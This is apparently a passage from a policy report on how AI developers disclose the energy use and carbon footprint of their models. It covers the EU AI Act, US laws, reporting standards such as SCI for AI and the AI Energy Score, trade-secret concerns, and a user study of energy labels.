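Anjinho closed the case in October. The headline of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) gives the result, which the Commission is free to ignore because an Ombudsman can't order an EU institution to do anything.

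The clause may still protect developers less than it appears to. Oliver and Bommasani state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could accept that a signatory had filled in the form correctly and still find that an "N/A" did not satisfy Annex XI.

### Does the Act cover the energy of answering questions?

The Parliament's June 2023 draft of the Act would have required developers to design systems so that their energy use could be measured and logged over their whole life. Ebert and colleagues describe how negotiators weakened the environmental provisions, especially those on inference, when a finished model answers users' requests. They propose interpreting the final text so that it covers inference.

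The wording of Annex XI supports the view that the energy disclosure covers more than training. Point 2(d) covers only the resources used "to train the model", while point 2(e) covers the energy consumption "of the model" without that limit. If lawmakers had meant training energy alone, they could have repeated the limit in point 2(d). But a provider can't know how much electricity its model uses on other companies' machines, which is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers expected a total.

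In a footnote to the Code's form, Oliver and Bommasani accept that a model's energy consumption includes inference. They limit the field to computation because inference energy also depends on things other than the model. The developer picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports the FLOPs and the hardware.

The number of FLOPs needed to generate 100,000 tokens does not determine how much electricity is used. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for this, at two FLOPs per parameter per token. An H100 could do this in 20 seconds at peak speed, but it would take 40 seconds at a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 50% and 200 seconds at 10%, and the electricity used would differ nearly as much. Developers also choose their own tasks, so their figures may not be comparable.

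Ebert and colleagues recommend measuring energy at each server and adding up the totals for all the servers used. Judging by the Brookhaven and Olmo 3 measurements, chip sensors alone would miss about a third of a server's electricity use. A building's meter can't separate one model's use from that of other jobs. Server readings still exclude network switches and cooling, so a developer would have to add an allowance for the switches and apply the site's PUE to account for cooling.

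### The 2026 consultation and the idea of a label

Article 53(5) of the Act lets the Commission settle such questions in a delegated act, a binding supplement to the law, on how to measure and calculate compute and energy. The form's instructions on methods apply only until then. The Commission hadn't adopted a delegated act when it began consulting on methods in April 2026, and the Ombudswoman's appeal in October suggests that the matter was still open.

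The consultation ran until mid-May as part of a study that the Commission had put out to tender in 2024. Spencer Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, lists the data that the Commission considers necessary:

- computational resources, including FLOPs, number format, power draw and load factors
- electricity consumption, from software or hardware measurements
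- hardware details, including chip models, location and data-centre overheads
- measurement methods, assumptions and information about the energy supply.

This list goes much further than the form. Location and overheads would allow a carbon estimate, and the number format would show which peak speed to use for MFU. It has no entry for chip manufacturing or cooling water, so a material footprint would still depend on outside research.

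According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission wanted answers from companies that supply components and services as well as from developers and deployers. This was also sensible, because suppliers hold the information that, when missing, justifies an "N/A". The AI Office plans to publish only a summary of aggregated results.

The study is also meant to support an energy and emissions label for AI. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for one under the AI Act. This is an obstacle to a compulsory label, because the power to define measurement methods does not let the Commission make companies display the results. The data-centre label has a stronger legal basis in the Energy Efficiency Directive. For models, the Commission could promote a voluntary label or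 propose new legislation.

A label would also need a unit for comparing models. Kilowatt-hours per year is a fair comparison for refrigerators because they all do the same job, but a model that uses more energy per answer may also solve harder problems. That is presumably why the consultation included questions on which performance indicators were suitable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand the documentation and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 2.

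White & Case expected the extra time to encourage developers to release models before the deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the deadline, so it apparently didn't think the extra time was worth an earlier release.

The Commission is still working on the procedure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports on draft rules from October under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total. Companies could see the case file only through outside advisers. A long limit would help with energy records, because errors in them could take years to come to light.

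In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law that included a delay to the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal did not change Annex XI or the starting date of the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The next scheduled opportunity to tighten the rules is August 2028, when the Commission must report on progress towards standards for energy-efficient models. White & Case note that the report may recommend binding measures.

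### Laws and bills in the United States

The main American state laws on advanced AI have not adopted similar energy requirements, although White & Case anticipated in 2025 that other jurisdictions might. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report with each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. A developer has to know its training compute to tell whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to publish that figure, the hardware it used or the energy it consumed. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is also about safety.

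Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the number of data points, which they may give as a general range. Like the ranges in the EU's public summary of training content, these ranges are too coarse for a useful estimate of compute.

The federal government came closer to collecting hardware data under President Biden. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs and about the location and total computing power of very large clusters. The EU's form doesn't cover location. Because the order's purpose was national security, it didn't cover energy, and the information wasn't for the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

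US Senator Ed Markey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in February 2024. The bill would have required the Environmental Protection Agency to study AI's environmental impact and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up a system for reporting it. The system would have covered more than Annex XI does, because it included the whole life of models and hardware, including electronic waste. But reporting would have been voluntary, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

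## Proposals for a common way of reporting

The AI Act's documentation form is closed to the public, but engineers, standards bodies, the UN and researchers have each proposed voluntary ways to make model footprints public and comparable. Some are for reporting results, such as tonnes of carbon, and others are for reporting the inputs outsiders could use to calculate them.

### Software Carbon Intensity for AI

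The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has the most detailed method. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) sets out a score, SCI for AI, that expresses emissions as a rate:

SCI = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ units of work

This method counts the energy used by all the hardware reserved for the software, including idle machines. It also counts embodied emissions, which are a share of the emissions from the hardware's manufacture, transport and disposal, in proportion to the fraction of its expected lifespan for which it is reserved. The method uses the carbon intensity of the local grid and does not subtract offsets, so Meta could not report zero emissions for Llama 4 under it.

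The system boundary depends on who is reporting. A provider counts every stage from planning to retirement, including data collection, synthetic data generation, training and evaluation. A consumer, such as a company that runs the finished model, counts the machines that answer requests, along with storage and monitoring. Consumers report results per token, image or second of video, or per another unit that suits the task. Providers can report per FLOP, training token or parameter.

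For example, generating the electricity to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model emitted about 470 tonnes, and Morrison and colleagues' rate of 0.013 kilograms per GPU-hour adds about 14 tonnes for the hardware. The total of 484 tonnes is about 81 grams per million training tokens, 15 milligrams per parameter, or 420 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

These rates are a poor guide to how much damage a training run did. If the Allen Institute had trained the same model on twice as much text, the training emissions would have doubled but the rate per token would have stayed the same. A rate works better for answering requests, where the customer wants a certain amount of work done. Developers that publish a rate for training should also publish the total.

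The hardware term is also uncertain. At 0.013 kilograms of CO2 equivalent an hour over the four-year life that Morrison and colleagues assume, one GPU accounts for about 455 kilograms, while Nvidia reports 164 for an H100. The larger figure may include part of the server. Two developers following the same formula could therefore differ nearly threefold on this term.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC adopted the general Software Carbon Intensity method in March 2024. The Green Software Foundation later extended the method to AI, and warns that the extension's units and boundaries may change. Nobody checks the scores, and the Foundation lists this as a limitation of the method.

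### The AI Energy Score

The AI Energy Score, which Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov publish on Hugging Face, covers only the electricity that a finished model uses. It compares models on the same tasks and names the hardware. Luccioni and colleagues report that for 1,000 queries, the GPUs used 0.06 watt-hours with a tiny question-answering model and 3,426 watt-hours with Command-R Plus, a large text generator from the Canadian company Cohere.

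The listed figures cover only the GPUs, not the rest of the server or the building, so they can't be compared with Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a Gemini prompt. They are easier to check than a company's own claim, because anyone with the same hardware can download an open model and repeat the test. For closed models, Luccioni and colleagues advise customers to ask the provider for a score or an equivalent.

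### ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE

In February 2026 ITU approved Recommendation L.1801, *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems*. It applies life-cycle assessment to AI systems, so its boundary is wider than the carbon score's, and it also covers the effects of using AI in other sectors. ETSI, a European standards body, has prepared a matching version, which had reached final draft by April.

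L.1801 describes how to carry out an assessment but provides no way to collect or check the results. Like other ITU recommendations, it is binding only if a government writes it into law. It covers single systems. According to ITU's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion on totals for cities, countries and the world was still under study, with a target date of November 2026.

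ITU lists mostly telecoms and equipment companies as the members that supported L.1801, such as Orange, Nokia, China Unicom and ZTE, along with the government of Colombia and the French telecoms regulator. None of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index is listed, so the standard may have had little input from the companies that hold the data about training.

ITU consults ISO/IEC's committee on AI and IEEE, the engineers' association, which has its own project, P7100, on measuring AI's environmental impacts. In a joint roadmap that ITU updated in 2026, the standards bodies say they want to avoid contradicting or duplicating one another. The Sustainable AI Coalition (2026), an international alliance that promotes the roadmap, describes the coordination as ongoing. It also planned a guide for the second half of 2026 to help public authorities buy sustainable AI. If governments required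 their suppliers to meet a standard, those suppliers would have a commercial reason to follow it even without a law.

### The UN initiative and the Antalya pledge

On 23 June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative and asked major AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints and to run all data centres on renewable electricity by 2030. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) describes the aim as public figures that can be compared across companies. This suggests that companies would report totals, which would not show the footprint of a single model.

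The announcement does not include a calculation method, a process for checking or a list of participating companies. The initiative is voluntary, and E&E News' *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* notes that Guterres's term expires at the end of the year. Continued pressure from the UN will depend on his successor.

On 16 November, ITU and Türkiye, the host of the COP31 climate conference, launched a second appeal, COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. Signatories commit to supporting assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts, and the text refers them to L.1801. Governments can choose further commitments from an annex, including to "progressively request" impact data from AI providers. By its own terms, the pledge creates no new obligations.

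When Türkiye released the text of the pledge in October, World Resources Institute called for the accountability that a voluntary pledge lacks in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). ITU (2026) promises to track progress every year until 2030, but the pledge only invites signatories to take stock together at the annual climate conferences.

The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, nine of them from countries. bdnews24's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports that Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Amazon declined to comment. ITU is keeping the pledge open for signature until the next conference, at the end of 2027.

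### What researchers ask for

Researchers' lists are more specific about inputs. Luccioni and colleagues propose four pathways:

1. Developers measure and disclose impacts at each stage, with the hardware, location, electricity source, uncertainty and method of dividing shared impacts.
2. Every organisation that builds, hosts or uses AI includes it in its own sustainability accounts and writes disclosure into its purchasing contracts.
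3. Standards bodies create rules for verifying the figures.
4. Governments make reporting compulsory, with separate figures by model, pattern of use and infrastructure.

They also want location-based accounting to be mandatory for AI services. They suggest that governments could enforce disclosure by making it a condition of public funding or of access to public markets.

Morrison and colleagues make four recommendations after their Olmo 3 study. Developers should report the environmental impact of every stage, including post-training and data generation. They should also report the impact of development, even if only as a multiple of the impact of the final runs. They should publish the data centre's PUE, water rate, type of cooling and power mix. GPU makers should disclose the impact of manufacturing, which Nvidia's carbon summaries do in part.

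The table compares what each proposal asks for with the figures needed for a footprint calculation. "Input" means that a developer needs the figure to calculate its score but could publish the score without disclosing the figure. A dash means that the proposal doesn't specifically ask for the figure. L.1801 has no column because it is an assessment method, not a list of figures to publish. The UN initiative has none because it asks only for results.

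| Figure | SCI for AI | AI Energy Score | Luccioni and colleagues | Morrison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Input | Yes | Yes | – |
| GPU-hours | Input | – | – | By stage |
| MFU | – | – | – | – |
| Measured energy | Yes, if available | GPUs only, for queries | By stage, measured or estimated | By stage |
| PUE | – | – | – | Yes |
| Location | Input | – | Yes | Power mix only |
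| Development compute | Input | – | Yes, in general terms | Yes, at least as a multiple |
| Service life | Input | – | – | – |
| Embodied impact | Input | – | From chipmakers, in general terms | From chipmakers |
| Mass of each element | – | – | – | – |

Falk and colleagues call for standard reporting of hardware utilisation, which would fill the empty MFU row. Besides the percentage, a standard field would have to specify the number format, how attention is counted and the period covered.

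Service life is an input to the carbon score, and metal estimates depend heavily on it, but none of the proposals would have operators publish how long their chips actually last. None would have chipmakers publish the mass of each element in a chip either, so even if every company followed every proposal in the table, researchers would still have to dissolve graphics cards in acid to find out how much copper a training run used up.

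### Trade secrets

The argument that disclosure would help competitors is somewhat persuasive for GPU-hours, because anyone can multiply them by a rental price to estimate what the training cost. Luccioni and colleagues' comparison with food labels doesn't quite answer this argument, since a list of ingredients doesn't reveal what the food cost to make.

Another reason MFU is sensitive is that it shows how well a company's engineers use their chips. A rival who knew the chip, the power draw and the grid could work it out from a carbon score. At Olmo 3's emissions of about 0.46 kilograms per GPU-hour, an H100 running at peak speed would emit 130 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The actual figure was about 420 grams, which implies an MFU of about 31%. But a developer that publishes its GPU-hours can keep its MFU and training compute private without making the footprint harder to estimate.

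Developers could keep their exact GPU-hours confidential by reporting a range. If the top of each range were twice the bottom, such as 16 to 32 million, an outsider who used the geometric mean, 22.6 million, would be at most 41% too high or 29% too low. By comparison, half the estimates from training compute in Wang and colleagues' test were off by 57% or more. A tenfold range, like the order of magnitude that national authorities get for compute under the EU's form, would be much less useful, because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 3.2 in either direction.

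A developer could also delay disclosure. Mistral published its assessment a year after releasing the model, when the figures were less useful to its rivals. Researchers who study trends over a decade, as Morand and colleagues did, would lose little from a year's delay. But customers choosing a model today, or a town deciding whether to accept a data centre, would not have the figures in time.

The remaining option is to file the inputs confidentially with an auditor, who would publish only the totals and an opinion on them. Mistral's assessment again comes close. This option protects secrets best but is the worst for research, because nobody outside can recalculate the result with different assumptions, such as a different service life. Auditors also need an agreed standard to check against, and Luccioni and colleagues point out that no unified one exists for AI. Confidentiality does not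 guarantee cooperation either, since only 36% of eligible data centres reported to the EU's confidential database.

Ranges therefore look like the best compromise for GPU-hours. Location and PUE need less protection, because neither shows how much computing a model took. A company may have security reasons for not naming a building, but the grid region would be enough for the carbon estimate.

### Missing data, unsettled methods and the cost of reporting

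A developer that rents its chips may not have all the data. The EU's Code has an exemption for such cases, which the Green Software Foundation calls a loophole. The Olmo 3 study supports that view, since the Allen Institute rents its machines and got most of the missing figures by asking its suppliers. The objection that developers lack the data is strongest for a cloud company's own chips and for embodied emissions, which the customer can't measure. Luccioni and colleagues would also require cloud companies to disclose the data, so that it reaches their customers.

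Others object that the methods are too immature to standardise. The Foundation concedes that the choice between average and marginal carbon intensity greatly affects a score. It says the EU's choice of energy alone may be sensible, partly because kilowatt-hours are simpler to verify and comparable between countries. However, they leave out the difference between clean and dirty grids.

This argument applies more to publishing only a finished score than to publishing inputs. GPU-hours, kilowatt-hours and a grid region don't go out of date when a method changes, and researchers can apply the new method to the old figures. Waiting for formal standards would lose the data in the meantime. Luccioni and colleagues expect those standards to take years and recommend interim methods.

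Averages can mislead too, as Google argues about its water use. In the AI Energy Score results, Google's T5 model with 11 billion parameters used 28 watt-hours for 1,000 text classifications and 178 watt-hours for 1,000 questions that required it to find the answer in a passage. A single grade for T5 would be wrong for one or both of these uses. Publishing figures by task, or by site for water, would solve this problem and would take more work but no new measurements.

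Reporting would burden small developers most. The Foundation admits that its method takes substantial investment, and that a company using it in the EU would have to report twice. Morrison and colleagues reply that detailed reporting is practical, because they accounted for a pipeline with many stages and several model variants. Their example is only partly convincing, because the institute trained all the models on one cluster and measured the power itself. A company with dozens of overlapping projects would find it harder to divide its development compute among them.

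Most of the useful information takes little effort to collect, though full life-cycle assessments take much more. A developer that rents GPUs can find the chip type, hours and region on its invoice, and free tools such as Code Carbon and Green Algorithms turn these into an estimate. Luccioni and colleagues suggest thresholds that would let organisations with a small impact do a lighter analysis. Small developers could likewise be exempt from the full assessment but still report chip type, hours and region. Size explains little of the current lack of disclosure, since the Allen Institute and the Tucano 2 team have published far more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

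### What happens when users see an energy label

Most of these proposals assume that people will act on the figures. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested this with 365 people in the UK, recruited through an online panel. Participants chose between two chatbots with the same invented name, one rated five stars for performance and the other three, and then used the one they had picked.

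A control group of 192 saw only the stars. The other 173 people also saw an energy grade modelled on the EU's label for appliances, an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one. Without the grades, 4.7% chose the three-star model. With them, 39.3% did, and the odds of choosing it were about 13 times as high. (The paper reports a chi-squared statistic of 269.63 for this difference. Its own counts give about 66, which is still far beyond chance.)

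The label had a larger effect on people with stronger environmental attitudes. In the control group, those attitudes had no detectable effect on which model participants chose, presumably because they could not see which one used less electricity.

Both chatbots were the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but the people who had picked the supposedly efficient one rated it lower. Their median score for satisfaction was 5.33, against 6.00 for the others, and their median score for quality was 5.00, against 5.33. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which expecting a worse product makes it seem worse.

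That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. People chose their own model, so those who cared about energy may have been harsher judges. If expectations did lower the ratings, the three stars are a more likely cause than the B energy grade, though Klesel and Messer acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects. A label might do no harm if both models had the same number of stars.

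They also looked for *moral licensing*, where people who have done something virtuous then allow themselves more of something else. Participants who chose the efficient model did not write noticeably more or longer prompts. However, the test covered only one short session and would probably have missed a small difference, so it can't rule the effect out.

The large shift in choices probably won't carry over fully to everyday use. The task was brief and nothing depended on the answer, whereas a lawyer or a doctor would have more reason to want five stars. If 39.3% of users chose the small model instead of 4.7%, and each user asked as many questions as before, total electricity would fall by at most 36%, even if the small model used none. As alternatives that ask less of the user, Klesel and Messer suggest making the efficient model the default or automatically sending each question to the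 smallest model that can handle it. A company could do either using its internal figures, without publishing anything.

Labels and research data therefore need separate rules. A label has to be simple, and a regulator could produce it from confidential figures, as the EU plans to do for data centres. But researchers can't convert a grade such as B back into kilowatt-hours, and a grade for answering questions doesn't cover training. To include training, a developer would have to divide the training footprint by the total number of answers the model will give, which nobody knows until the model is retired.

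A label also needs checking more than a published number does. Researchers have caught errors in published GPU-hours by comparing them with the chip count, the length of the run and the size of the model, but users can't check a letter this way. Klesel and Messer made up the F and the B for two copies of one model, and more than a third of the people who saw them chose accordingly.
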